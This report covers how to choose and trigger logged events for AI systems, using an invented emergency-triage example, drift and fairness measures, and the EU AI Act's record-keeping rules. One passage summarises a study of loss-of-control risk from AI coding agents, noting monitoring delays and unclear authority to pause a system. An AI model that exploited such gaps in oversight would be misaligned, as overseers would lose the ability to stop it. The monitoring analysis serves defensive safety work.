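Some assumptions are too general for a single log entry to refute. For example, one overdue measurement does not prove that staff generally neglect waiting patients. A safety performance indicator (SPI) tests such assumptions by combining many events into a measure and comparing it with a threshold.

Safety performance indicators (SPIs) come from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. Under the standard, a developer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane require an SPI to have a measured value, a threshold to compare it with, and a claim in the safety case that depends on the result. If the value is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim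 is false and the developer has to correct the argument or the system.

The definition excludes many popular measures. How smoothly a vehicle corners may matter to passengers, but it is an SPI only if a safety claim depends on it. Similarly, the triage system's average response time would be an ordinary performance figure unless the safety case claims that nurses always receive a proposal before they have to decide.

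An SPI also helps the team complete the event list, because they can ask which events they need to calculate it. Suppose the safety case claims that staff repeat vital-sign measurements on time. To measure this, the team needs to count both the measurements that fell due and those that were late.

Koopman and Kane add that a violation may be detectable only in data from many vehicles. If the safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident does not refute it. The provider of the triage system would likewise have to combine data from many hospitals to check a claim about rare errors, so the hospitals would need to log the same events in the same way.

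Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, show how such counts can change the confidence in a claim. They used a simulated car with a machine-learning component that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, the component detected 2,334 cones and missed 106. With *r* observations in favour of a claim and *s* against it, they calculate:

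- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

For the cone detector, this gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001, before an adjustment for doubts about the test data. While the car is driving, a monitor checks in each video frame whether the share of nearby cones that the detector missed exceeds a threshold. Confidence in the claim rises gradually while the threshold isn't exceeded and falls at once when it is, because the researchers chose a faster reaction to danger than standard Bayesian updating would give.

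The same formulas show what the triage team would gain from logging ordinary cases. If staff took 18 measurements on time and 2 late in a hypothetical night, the uncertainty would be 0.09. With 1,800 on time and 200 late, 10% would still be late, but the uncertainty would fall to 0.001.

In the cone example, the simulator has the position of every cone, but few real systems have such complete information. The triage team can count overdue measurements directly, but it has to wait for later measurements or diagnoses to count wrong priorities.

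A violation of a well-chosen SPI is reliable evidence that the associated claim is false, but *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) notes that a claim can also be false without a violation. For example, if hurried staff copy the first set of readings into the form for the second, the log will show that the second set was taken on time, even though nobody examined the patients again.

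### Recent analyses of AI systems

The closest published case to the triage example is *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026), which applies STPA to a clinician who uses an AI system to diagnose patients. Starting from five control actions, the analysis found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios that could cause them. In some, the clinician accepts a diagnosis without checking it, while in others the clinician ignores the system even when it is right. An event list for such a system therefore needs to cover both the clinician's agreement and disagreement with the AI.

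Several techniques can indicate which parts of an image influenced an AI system's diagnosis, and Hagiwara and colleagues also proposed that disagreement between these techniques could mark a case as risky. They compared two of them on 40 images of skin lesions, scoring the overlap between the highlighted regions from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) and counting 0.4 or less as low. The average score was 0.13, and almost every image would trigger a warning. Their example of low agreement scored 0.363, nearly three times the average. A second pair of techniques, which compare medical concepts instead of image regions, agreed much more often on a different scale and might separate the cases better. These results are a good reason to try out a proposed event on real or test data before adding it to the list.

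In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied another medical system, a robot that holds patients in position during breast X-rays. They combined STPA with SHARD, a method in which analysts take each flow of information or service and ask what would happen if it were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. Many of the hazards involved no component failure and came from premature actions, mismatched timing and people misreading the robot's state. To detect such cases, a log has to contain the order of events and what the screen showed at the time. In the triage system, the log would need to show whether the screen still displayed the previous patient's readings.

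Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to AI coding agents inside a company that develops advanced AI. They modelled a generic company from public documents, so their findings may not match what companies do internally. The documents described technical monitoring in some detail but didn't specify who would carry out four control actions, including the decision to pause or restrict a system. The researchers also questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay could keep up with an agent's actions. An event list can have the same weaknesses if it names the right event but nobody receives the entry in time to act on it.

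These three studies turned their findings into design guidelines, safety requirements and requests for disclosure. They support using STPA to find hazards in AI systems, including hazards that involve no component failure. None of them tested whether an event list derived from STPA catches more problems in service than a list that experts wrote without it.

### The first event list for the triage system

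The table contains the invented triage team's first event list. The step numbers refer to the sequence at the start of this section.

| Event | Hazardous situation | Step observed | Reason for inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure reading is missing when the software proposes a priority | A seriously ill patient waits unobserved with too low a priority | 2 | Warns that the proposal may overlook early signs of shock |
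| Readings arrive from a type of monitor that the provider has not assessed | The same | 2 | Refutes the assumption that inputs resemble those in the tests |
| Software proposes a priority | The same | 3 | Helps to explain later harm, and provides the total for calculating rates |
| No proposal appears within the expected time | A patient waits with no priority at all | 3 | Warns staff to assess the patient without the software |
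| Nurse confirms or changes the proposed priority | A seriously ill patient waits unobserved with too low a priority | 4 | Tests the assumption that the software rarely underrates patients |
| A reading arrives after the nurse has set the priority | The same | 4 | Helps to explain why the nurse accepted a wrong priority |
| Repeat measurements become overdue | The same | 6 | Warns that nobody may be observing the patient, and refutes the assumption that staff do so on time |
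| Second set of measurements is much worse than the first | The same | 7 | Warns while treatment can still help, and may reveal a mistake that the nurse missed |

The list needs both of the last two events. If nobody measures a patient again, there is no second reading to show that the patient got worse, so a list with only the final event would miss the people in greatest danger. Logging only overdue measurements would miss patients who deteriorate even though staff check on them on time.

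The team still has to turn "much worse" and "within the expected time" into exact rules that software can apply. The entry for a proposal stores the software's version, the vital signs and the proposed priority. The team chose to leave out the nurse's notes because they are full of personal details and the hospital already keeps them in the patient's record.

### Why count hazardous situations as well as harms?

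Almost every event in the table occurs before anyone is harmed. Logging only the cases that end in harm would leave the team with very little to learn from, though it would save a lot of storage.

Risk management for medical devices provides a simple way to calculate the difference. It splits the probability of harm, P, into two parts:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the chance that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the chance that the situation leads to harm. Suppose an emergency department sees 100,000 patients a year, P1 is 1/500 and P2 is 1/20. The department would have 200 hazardous situations and 10 harms a year, so P, the chance of harm per patient, is 1 in 10,000. If the hospital studies the hazardous situations, it has 20 times as many cases to learn from as it would if it studied only the harms.

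The hospital can also detect changes sooner from the larger number. Suppose a software update doubles P1. Hazardous situations would rise from about 17 a month to about 33, which is more than chance would normally produce. Harms would rise from just under one a month to just under two. Since a month with two harms was already quite common before the update, the hospital might need most of a year to be sure that anything had changed.

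These calculations assume that the hospital can recognise a hazardous situation when it occurs, which the software cannot do reliably. It can detect that a measurement is overdue, but not whether the patient is seriously ill. Some entries will therefore concern people with a sprained ankle, and some seriously ill patients will produce no entry. Someone has to review some cases by hand to find out how well the events match the real hazardous situations.

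The hospital also has to keep counting harms, because P2 can change while P1 stays the same. If the waiting room becomes so crowded that ill patients wait twice as long, P2 might rise from 1/20 to 1/10. The log would still contain 200 hazardous situations, but 20 patients would be harmed instead of 10.

### Hazards that nobody imagined

One objection to this procedure is that it produces events only for hazards someone has thought of. Leveson claims in the *STPA Handbook* that STPA can find "unknown unknowns" early in development that engineers previously discovered only once a system was operating.

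The claim is plausible for unexpected interactions between parts already in the control structure. Hagiwara and colleagues' study had five control actions and four types of unsafe control, which give 20 combinations to consider, including many that nobody would have thought of unprompted. If the invented team had listed "nurse requests a proposal" as a control action, asking what happens when the request comes too early would have led it to the problem of night-shift nurses requesting proposals before typing their notes.

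But the team drew only three control actions and left this one out, assuming that the software would propose a priority once the nurse had finished the form. The systematic questions could not cover an action missing from the diagram. The patient records will not supply the missing information later either, because in this example they contain the final notes but not when the nurse typed them.

Analysts use judgement to decide what goes into the diagram. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. Hagiwara and colleagues say that no hazard analysis can guarantee completeness, yet in the same sentence they describe their scenarios as covering "the full space" of relevant failures between clinician and AI. Their analysis left out data quality and errors in the algorithm, so a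 team that copied its scope would have no reason to log a missing blood pressure reading.

One remedy is to continue the analysis after the system is in use. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes an analysis that began before the clinic had treated anyone with the new equipment, when no one on the team had experience with it. The team then extended the analysis using what they learned through the first year of treatments.

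SPIs can help too, because they measure whether a claim is true without requiring anyone to know why it might be false. If the triage provider tracks the share of low-priority patients who have much worse measurements later, that share will rise on night shifts even if no one has thought of the missing notes. The provider could then start looking for what goes wrong at night, although the existing log would not contain the cause.

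Someone still has to think of the harm before they can write the claim that such an indicator needs. Suppose the triage screen faces the waiting room, and other patients can read a note about someone's violent partner. This interference with privacy would count as harm under the European drafts. But a safety case that deals only with delayed treatment contains no claim about who can see the screen, so every indicator could stay within its threshold while other patients read the note.

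## How is a relevant event turned into a rule for recording it?

The triage team's first event list did not define "much worse" or "within the expected time". Under CEN's draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, logs record events "according to pre-defined criteria", so the team has to define each condition before the event happens.

To define "much worse", the team might use an early warning score, which hospitals calculate from vital signs to show how ill a patient is. The team might log an event whenever the score rises by at least three points between consecutive sets of measurements. But a patient whose score rises by two points at each of three repeat measurements would end up six points worse without triggering a log entry. To catch such cases, the software would have to compare each new score with the patient's first one.

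### Five kinds of trigger

Triggers differ in what the software has to keep track of. The thresholds and time limits in this table are invented.

| Kind of trigger | Example from the triage system | What the software needs |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete occurrence | A nurse changes the proposed priority | A signal when the nurse saves the change |
| Crossed threshold | The early warning score rises by three points or more | The earlier score and the limit |
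| Expected event that fails to arrive in time | Nobody repeats the measurements within 30 minutes | A timer, a time limit and a rule for stopping the timer |
| Sequence across components | The monitor's blood pressure reading arrives after the nurse has set the priority on the triage screen | Comparable timestamps and a shared patient identifier |
| Statistic over a window | Nurses correct more than 15% of proposals in a week | A count of all proposals, including those nurses confirmed |

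Discrete occurrences are the easiest to log because the software is already doing something when they happen, so the developer only has to make it also write an entry.

When a value hovers around a threshold, such as a patient's blood pressure moving back and forth across 90, the log fills with entries about a single episode. The usual remedy is a second limit for resetting the trigger. A trigger that fires below 90 might not reset until the pressure rises above 95.

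A threshold can also be relative. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefit of Hindsight*, built a recording system for large computer networks with ready-made triggers for errors, rare categories and values above a chosen percentile. A trigger for the longest 1% of waits would adapt to each hospital without anyone setting a number of minutes. But if every wait gradually doubled, the trigger would still pick out about 1% of patients, so the longer waits would not show up in the number of entries.

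A trigger that records a missing event depends on a timer. If staff take the patient for an X-ray and nobody stops the timer, the log will contain a false entry. If the timer crashes, the log will show no overdue measurements, just as it would on a night when every measurement was taken on time. A regular entry confirming that the timer is running would show which of these had happened. ISO/IEC 24970 mentions periodic health checks of this kind as an example of scheduled logging.

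Recording events in the right order depends on accurate clocks. If the blood pressure monitor's clock is three minutes slow, a reading that arrived after the nurse's decision can appear to have arrived before it. The international draft requires timestamps to be accurate enough for the type of event and its role, and recommends that log entries follow the order of events where technically feasible. The next section covers the further problems raised by sequences that pass through several people or AI agents.

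A statistic calculated over a window of time has no single timestamp, so its log entry needs the start and end of the window, the number of cases and the threshold in force at the time. Without these, someone reading "correction rate high" a year later could not tell whether it meant 3 corrections out of 15 or 300 out of 1,500.

### The trigger catalogue in ISO/IEC 24970

Clause 7 of ISO/IEC 24970 groups triggers by source. Under operation, the 2025 draft lists software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, user requests and their outcomes, and the transmission of user information. Under automated monitoring, it lists adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, out-of-domain inputs and model drift, along with logging for audits of how a model was developed. The third group is human oversight, which VDE summarises as interventions by users or operators.

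A single group in this classification can include several of the five kinds of trigger above. A software error is a discrete occurrence, an outlier input usually crosses a threshold, and drift and bias are statistics. One fact can also belong in two groups. A nurse's correction comes from human oversight, but a rise in the weekly correction rate comes from automated monitoring, because no individual nurse can see it.

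None of the headings in clause 7 covers an expected event that fails to occur, or events in the wrong order. A team that used the catalogue as a checklist could therefore leave out overdue measurements. The draft does allow such triggers elsewhere, since its examples of conditional logging include events triggered by policy rules, and "repeat the measurements within 30 minutes" is such a rule. The catalogue is more useful for checking a list derived from hazard analysis than for writing the list in the first place. The triage team, for example, might notice from the catalogue that its own list has no event for an attempted attack.

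### Gradual change

Suppose the population around the hospital is ageing, and the triage system was less accurate for older patients in its tests. The change is gradual, so no single arrival marks the point at which the system becomes unsuitable for its patients. The team has to choose a measure of the change and a value at which it counts as an event.

One widely used measure is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check whether their current customers still resemble those on whose data they built a credit model. It compares the share of cases in each group with the share in the reference data:

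PSI = sum over all groups of (*P* − *q*) × ln(*P* / *q*)

Here *q* is a group's share in the reference data, *P* is its share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is 0 if the shares haven't changed. The table applies it to three age groups, using invented monthly data.

| Month | Under 40 | 40 to 69 | 70 and over | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 30% | 20% | – |
| 1 | 45% | 30% | 25% | 0.016 |
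| 2 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.063 |
| 3 | 35% | 30% | 35% | 0.137 |
| 4 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.241 |
| 5 | 25% | 30% | 45% | 0.376 |

In month 3, for example, the youngest group contributes (0.35 − 0.50) × ln(0.35 / 0.50) = 0.0535, the middle group contributes nothing, and the oldest contributes (0.35 − 0.20) × ln(0.35 / 0.20) = 0.0839.

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the usual rule of thumb. A PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything above that a substantial one. With a threshold of 0.1, the triage system would log an event in month 3. With 0.25, it would log nothing until month 5, when the share of patients aged 70 and over has more than doubled. The patients are the same in both cases, so the threshold alone decides when the event occurs.

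The choice of reference matters just as much. The software has to compare each month's data with the data on which the provider tested the system. If it compared each month with the one before, the PSI would never exceed 0.017, no sensible threshold would produce an entry, and a slow change could continue indefinitely without counting as an event.

Chance variation can also trigger an entry. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with daily random samples from the reference data, so any alarm was false. With a PSI threshold of 0.2 and 50 cases a day, an alarm occurred on all 30 days. Alarms occurred on an average of 12 days with 150 cases a day, 1.6 days with 200, and zero with 300.

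Even when nothing has changed, the PSI averages about (number of groups − 1) / (number of cases). Singh used ten groups, so with 50 cases the average would be 9/50 = 0.18, just below the threshold. The software ran this test on 14 variables every day. A hypothetical department with 100,000 patients a year sees about 274 a day, which is enough for a daily PSI. Its night shift might see only 50, and the same trigger would go off so often that staff would start ignoring it.

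A measure that raises few false alarms may still miss real changes. In Singh's experiment, an alternative called MMD raised almost no false alarms but missed nearly all of the real changes that Singh introduced later. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 and detected the larger shifts on up to 90% of days.

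du Pisanie and colleagues describe a way to fit the threshold to the number of cases. The software draws many random samples of the right size from the reference shares, calculates the PSI of each, and takes the value that only 5% of them exceed. For the three age groups, this gives a threshold of about 0.12 with 50 patients and 0.02 with 274. With very large samples, however, purely statistical thresholds react to trivial changes. In one of the paper's examples, a standard test rejects stability because the share of men among 100,000 customers has moved from 50% to 50.5%.

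A drift measure also does not show whether the change does any harm. More older patients might be arriving, for example, while the triage system still ranks them well. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) tested how well a threshold fixed in advance separated periods of stable and unstable performance. The 30-day window delayed detection because at first it still contained many scans from before the change. The monitor missed 27 of the 479 windows counted from the presumed start of the drift, but none of the 449 counted from 30 days later. A shorter window would shorten the delay but contain fewer cases, which makes false alarms more likely.

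### Harm that shows only in groups

In a hypothetical quarter, the department treats 1,250 seriously ill patients. Too low a priority is assigned to 32 of the 1,000 who don't need an interpreter (3.2%) and 18 of the 250 who do (7.2%). The overall rate is 4.0%, which might look acceptable.

No single log entry shows the difference, because each of the 50 entries concerns one patient with one wrong priority, and the 18 look just like the 32. The event is the gap between two rates. To calculate it, the team needs to know who was seriously ill, which priority each patient received and who needed an interpreter. The first event list does not include interpreter use, so if the hospital keeps no other record of it, nobody can work out the two rates afterwards.

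The window has to be long enough to distinguish a real gap from chance. If both groups had the same error rate, chance would produce a gap this large in about one quarter in 250, but in about one month in ten. The team might therefore calculate the rates monthly but base the trigger on a rolling quarter.

Comparing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If the team runs independent tests on 15 characteristics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54%. The team can use the hazard analysis to choose characteristics that plausibly affect the ranking. Interpreter use is a good candidate because the software relies on typed notes, which may be shorter when the nurse and patient do not share a language.

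Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a method for finding such gaps on synthetic data covering 16 medical prediction tasks. They point out that finding no gap can mean that none exists, that the analysts looked at the wrong characteristics, or that the group was too small, and that the printed output is the same in all three cases. For missed cases, whether the smaller group is large enough depends on how many of its members actually have the condition. In the triage example, only the 250 seriously ill patients who need an interpreter count, not the thousands with minor complaints.

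Roy and colleagues also monitored the gaps over time. Their monitor's false alarms and missed changes depended much more on the simulated set of patients than on the disease. They conclude that a threshold tuned on one set of patients does not transfer to another. If this also holds for real patients, the triage provider cannot set one threshold at its first hospital and use it at all the others.

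Sometimes the input itself is wrong. Roy and colleagues cite a 2020 study of pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen. The devices failed to show dangerously low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. The triage log would contain a normal-looking reading for the patients whose low oxygen was missed, so no trigger on that reading would fire. Only a comparison with blood tests, grouped by skin colour or ethnicity, could reveal the error.

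### What limits recording

Writing a log entry takes very little time. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) measured a tamper-evident log for AI agents that added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 bytes without the tamper-evident features. In *CascadeLedger* (2026), a recorder for requests that pass through several language models took a median of 0.24 milliseconds and 1,168 bytes per request.

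Deciding whether to log an event can take much more time and computation than storing it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that scanning content before an action took a median of 8.3 milliseconds in one system, and that some checks need a separate call to an AI model. In the triage system, storing the nurse's notes would take little time or computation, but asking a language model whether each note mentions chest pain would take much more. A simple trigger that fires too often may therefore be better than a complex one that delays the proposal.

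The amount of storage logs need depends on the scale of the system. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a single AI agent whose logs took up 41.3 megabytes after 19 days, including 24,035 entries on its processing cycles. *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that one e-commerce system at the Chinese technology company Alibaba produced about 20 million gigabytes of detailed records every day. It estimates that storing the records of five services in full would cost about $115,000 a month.

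The triage system is much closer to the single agent. If each of 100,000 patients a year produced 20 entries of 512 bytes, the log would grow by about one gigabyte a year. These figures are invented, and they exclude continuous readings from monitors, which could take up far more space. But neither speed nor storage gives the triage team a strong reason to leave out ordinary events. None of the studies measured a hospital system, so the team would still have to test its own.

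Review takes more effort. The same log would contain two million entries a year, which nobody could read. Even a narrow selection can be too much. If measurements became overdue for 10% of patients, there would be 10,000 such entries a year, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take 333 hours. The department has 200 hazardous situations a year, so even if every one of them produced an overdue measurement, only one entry in 50 would lead a reviewer to a hazardous situation.

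Data protection law sets another limit. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose, and sets stricter conditions for health data. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that a provider's retention and deletion policies must be consistent with the GDPR. According to VDE's summary of ISO/IEC 24970, only logs needed for regulatory or legal purposes should be kept long term.

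These rules affect both the number of entries and what each one contains. To compare error rates, the triage team needs to know whether a patient required an interpreter, but not for which language. A yes-or-no field reveals less about a patient's origin than a field that says "Tigrinya". The hospital could also calculate the rates itself and send the provider only the totals, although very small totals can still identify people.

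Logs contain data about staff too. *Accountability Capture* (2025) argues that record-keeping can have harmful as well as good effects. If nurses believe that managers count their corrections to the software, some may stop making them. The log would then weaken the safeguard it was supposed to monitor, and the drop in corrections would look like an improvement.

### What a random sample misses

Developers of large computer systems often reduce their logs by keeping a random sample, such as 1% of all cases. This works well for common events. In the hypothetical department, 1% of a year's patients is 1,000 people, enough to estimate to within about three percentage points how often nurses confirm a proposal.

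It works badly for rare ones. Each of the year's 200 hazardous situations has a 99% chance of being left out, so the probability of missing all of them is:

0.99^200 ≈ 0.13

The log contains two hazardous situations on average, and there is a 13% chance that it contains none. For a kind that occurs 20 times a year, the chance of missing every case is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The hospital would have to log about 14% of all patients to have a 95% chance of catching even one of the 20, and one case is rarely enough to find a cause. The log also would not show the gap for patients who need an interpreter, since a 1% sample would include only two or three of the 250 in a quarter.

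Huang and colleagues measured how often sampling left analysts without the records they needed. Alibaba kept records of some requests at random and used rules to choose others after the requests had finished. Over 30 days, 27% of analysts' searches failed because the system had discarded the record they wanted. In one case, analysts needed records of requests from four days earlier that nobody could have identified as important at the time.

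Sampling may also be hard to reconcile with the AI Act. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which presents a tool for finding compliance gaps, classifies logging by sampling alone as a gap. Article 12 does not mention sampling, so this is the researchers' interpretation. But the article does require a system to be able to record relevant events, and a random sample selects cases regardless of relevance.

### Recording on a trigger or keeping a rolling buffer

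A trigger can record every case that meets its condition, rather than leaving some out by chance, but it fires after something has already gone wrong. If the triage system starts saving detailed monitor readings only once a patient's score has risen by three points, the detailed readings from before the rise are lost.

A rolling buffer solves this by saving everything temporarily and overwriting the oldest data. When a trigger fires, the software copies the relevant part of the buffer to the log. Zhang and colleagues compare their version, Hindsight, to a car's dashboard camera that keeps the last hour of footage after a sudden jolt.

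They tested Hindsight on a simulated network of 93 services, marking 1% of requests as problem cases after those requests had finished. Random sampling of 1% caught about 1% of these cases. Hindsight caught 99 to 100% and reduced the number of requests the network could handle by less than 3.5%. A third method, which sends everything to a central collector and filters it there, caught nearly all of them at 1,000 requests a second but only 28% at 3,000, because the collector could not keep up.

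The buffer helps only if the trigger fires in time. With 100 megabytes of memory on each machine, Hindsight recovered more than 90% of cases when the trigger came three seconds late, but fewer than 20% at 6.4 seconds. A hospital produces data far more slowly, so at the invented rate of 20 entries per patient, the same 100 megabytes would hold about five weeks' worth. This would be enough for a patient who deteriorates in the waiting room, but not for the stroke patient, because eleven months pass before a specialist connects the injury with the wait.

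A buffer can also preserve cases other than the one that set off the trigger. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, an unusually long queue caused the system to save the ten previous requests, including the slow one that had caused the queue. Likewise, one patient's measurements may become overdue because the patients who arrived just before her kept every nurse busy. A log of only her data would not show this.

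The buffer helps protect privacy because it deletes most details after a few weeks unless a trigger has marked them. This is also its main drawback for hazard analysis, because it deletes the evidence of any event for which the team has not thought of a trigger.

### Should the system log everything?

The case for logging everything is that it is hard to know in advance what will matter. This causes problems in practice, as Alibaba's failed searches show. A provider can delete a useless entry later but cannot recreate a missing one. The measured storage requirements strengthen the case for small systems, since a year of triage events would fit on a memory stick.

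Logging everything does not remove the need for a hazard analysis, because a system can only log what its developers have equipped it to detect. The triage software cannot record that a measurement is overdue until someone has set a time limit, or whether an interpreter was used until the form has a field for it. Storing every byte that passes through the software would not supply either piece of information.

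Supporters of selective logging argue that it reduces review time and better protects privacy. *Record-Keeping* also favours selecting data based on the risk assessment. A short list makes it easier to assign each event to someone who will respond to it.

The weakness of this approach is that any hazard the risk assessment overlooks will also be overlooked when choosing what to log. The argument about review time is also less persuasive than it looks, because a hospital can store many entries and alert staff to only a few. The privacy argument is stronger, because an entry that nobody reads can still leak, and patients have little say in whether the hospital keeps it.

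Mint, a system by Huang and colleagues, is an option between the two. It separates what requests have in common from the details that vary, then keeps a basic record of every request and the full details of selected ones. This reduced storage to an average of 2.7% of the original volume. Alibaba used Mint in production for more than two months.

The triage team could do something similar. For every patient, the system would keep a short entry with the software's version, the vital signs, the proposed and final priorities, the times of both and whether the patient needed an interpreter. The detailed monitor readings would go into a buffer that holds them for five weeks, and a trigger would save the readings around each suspicious event. The short entries would provide the totals for calculating rates. If the hospital keeps them long enough, they would also still be available when the specialist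 reviews the stroke patient's case.

This intrudes on privacy more than logging only suspicious cases, because the hospital stores health data about thousands of people whose treatment went well. But without those records, the team could not calculate that 7.2% of one group received too low a priority. The team would still miss the night-shift problem, because neither the short entry nor the buffer includes the time the nurse typed the notes.

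## Which events matter when people or AI agents share the work?

The time a nurse types her notes matters only in relation to when the software makes its proposal. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that most AI logs leave out this kind of fact. They record inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. But many serious failures come from how people and the system work together, such as when roles are unclear, someone delegates badly, nobody carries out the expected oversight, or a misunderstanding goes uncorrected.

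The paper calls this the interaction-trace gap and proposes a minimum schema with six kinds of record. The examples in the table are invented.

| Record in the schema | Example from the triage system |
|---|---|
| Authority transitions | A nurse hands a patient over to a colleague at the end of a shift |
| Declared and observed role of the system | The instructions call the priority a suggestion, but nurses accept almost every one |
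| Oversight checkpoints | The nurse confirms or changes the priority |
| Repair episodes | A nurse notices the previous patient's readings on the screen and asks for a new proposal |
| Grounding signals, here signs of whether the person and the system have the same information | The notes mention chest pain, but the nurse typed them after the proposal appeared |
| Final decision ownership | The log identifies the nurse who set the final priority |

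Some of these are much easier to detect than others. The software can log a new proposal or a change of user as it happens. The system's observed role only shows up in a count over many weeks. Repairs often happen in conversation, so if a nurse tells a colleague "ignore the 4, she's a 2", the log will contain at most the correction, not the reason for it.

The paper also argues that the usual logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. It describes this as a technical interpretation, and an authority could reach a different one. Hazard analysis gives the triage team a better reason to log these events. The nurse is the main safeguard against a priority that is too low, and the team cannot judge how well that safeguard works without a record of these events.

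### The Air Canada chatbot

One of the paper's two examples is a dispute over a plane ticket. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. Its answer was that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel.

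Air Canada refused to give a customer a refund and argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told the customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

Moffatt's own screenshot was the evidence of what the chatbot had written. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot. About three months after the conversation, an employee had admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

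An ordinary log of outputs would have preserved the chatbot's answer, so the case does not by itself show that ordinary logs contain too little. But such a log would probably not have flagged the contradiction, because the software had not crashed and the answer would not have looked like an error. To log the contradiction as an event, the airline would have needed a check that compared answers about fares with its published policy.

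The case is also very different from triage. It concerned a refund in Canada, and the tribunal could decide it without a log. The paper's other example is a synthetic hiring workflow, so it can show how the schema works but not how often such failures occur in real companies. No one has tested whether the schema would catch more of these failures than an ordinary log.

### Does a quick confirmation count as oversight?

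Suppose the triage log shows a proposal at 21:14:03 and a nurse's confirmation at 21:14:05. Two seconds may be enough if she has just examined the patient and already decided on a 4, but she could also have pressed the button without looking, and the log entry would be identical.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a person approving or rejecting a proposed action, with the decision logged, is the meaningful human oversight that the AI Act envisions. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the Act has separate articles on logging and on oversight, so keeping a log does not fulfil the oversight duty. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) adds that a record can satisfy the logging requirement without showing that effective oversight was possible.

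The stricter view is more convincing. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) makes the same point about overrides, where a person rejects the system's output. The record of an override alone cannot show whether it reflected real judgement or was a formality. A confirmation contains even less information because it leaves the proposal unchanged.

A security standard from the non-profit OWASP, quoted in *Agentic process evidence*, requires audit logs of certain critical actions to include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. The triage team could also log what was on the screen, whether the nurse could change the priority, and how many patients were waiting. These details could show that she had no realistic chance to check, though they would not reveal what she was thinking.

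Even the approver's identity can be missing from the log. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up logging with Article 12 in mind but could trace usage only to the customer's organisation. Identifying individuals would have meant reworking how users log in, and could have raised privacy concerns. With such a log, the triage provider could not tell whether every nurse in a hospital occasionally corrected the software or one nurse made all the corrections.

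A long series of confirmations is more informative than a single one. Suppose the software proposes too low a priority for 2% of patients, and a careful nurse notices half of these mistakes. She would correct about 10 proposals in 1,000. The chance that she would correct none is:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

A nurse who confirms 1,000 proposals in a row is therefore almost certainly not checking them in this way, unless her patients are unusually simple cases. If she corrects ten, she may still not have looked at the other 990. Solozobov similarly suggests monitoring changes in decision times and override rates. But if managers start to treat fast confirmations as negligence, nurses can wait a few seconds before pressing the button.

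### Events that agents add to the list

The triage software only makes a proposal, but an AI agent takes many steps towards a goal and uses tools, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone reviews them. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports that a typical run of the agents studied had tens to a few hundred recorded steps, and one representative case had 64.

Suppose the hospital adds an agent to manage the waiting room. It reminds staff to repeat measurements, cancels reminders that are no longer needed, and keeps notes for later shifts. When a patient needs a cubicle, the agent requests one from a second agent, which belongs to the supplier of the hospital's bed-management software. The table lists events that the team would have to consider.

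| Event | Invented example | Reason to log it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The agent cancels a reminder to repeat a patient's measurements | It removes a safeguard for that patient |
| Change of permission | An administrator allows the agent to change priorities as well as read them | It refutes the assumption that only nurses set priorities |
| Handover between agents | The waiting-room agent asks the bed agent for a cubicle | The request, or part of it, may get lost |
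| Write to memory | The agent stores the note "cubicle 6 is closed" | Later decisions may rely on the note after it has become wrong |
| Change to the logging settings | Someone turns off the logging of cancelled reminders | Without this entry, the silence would look like a night with no cancellations |

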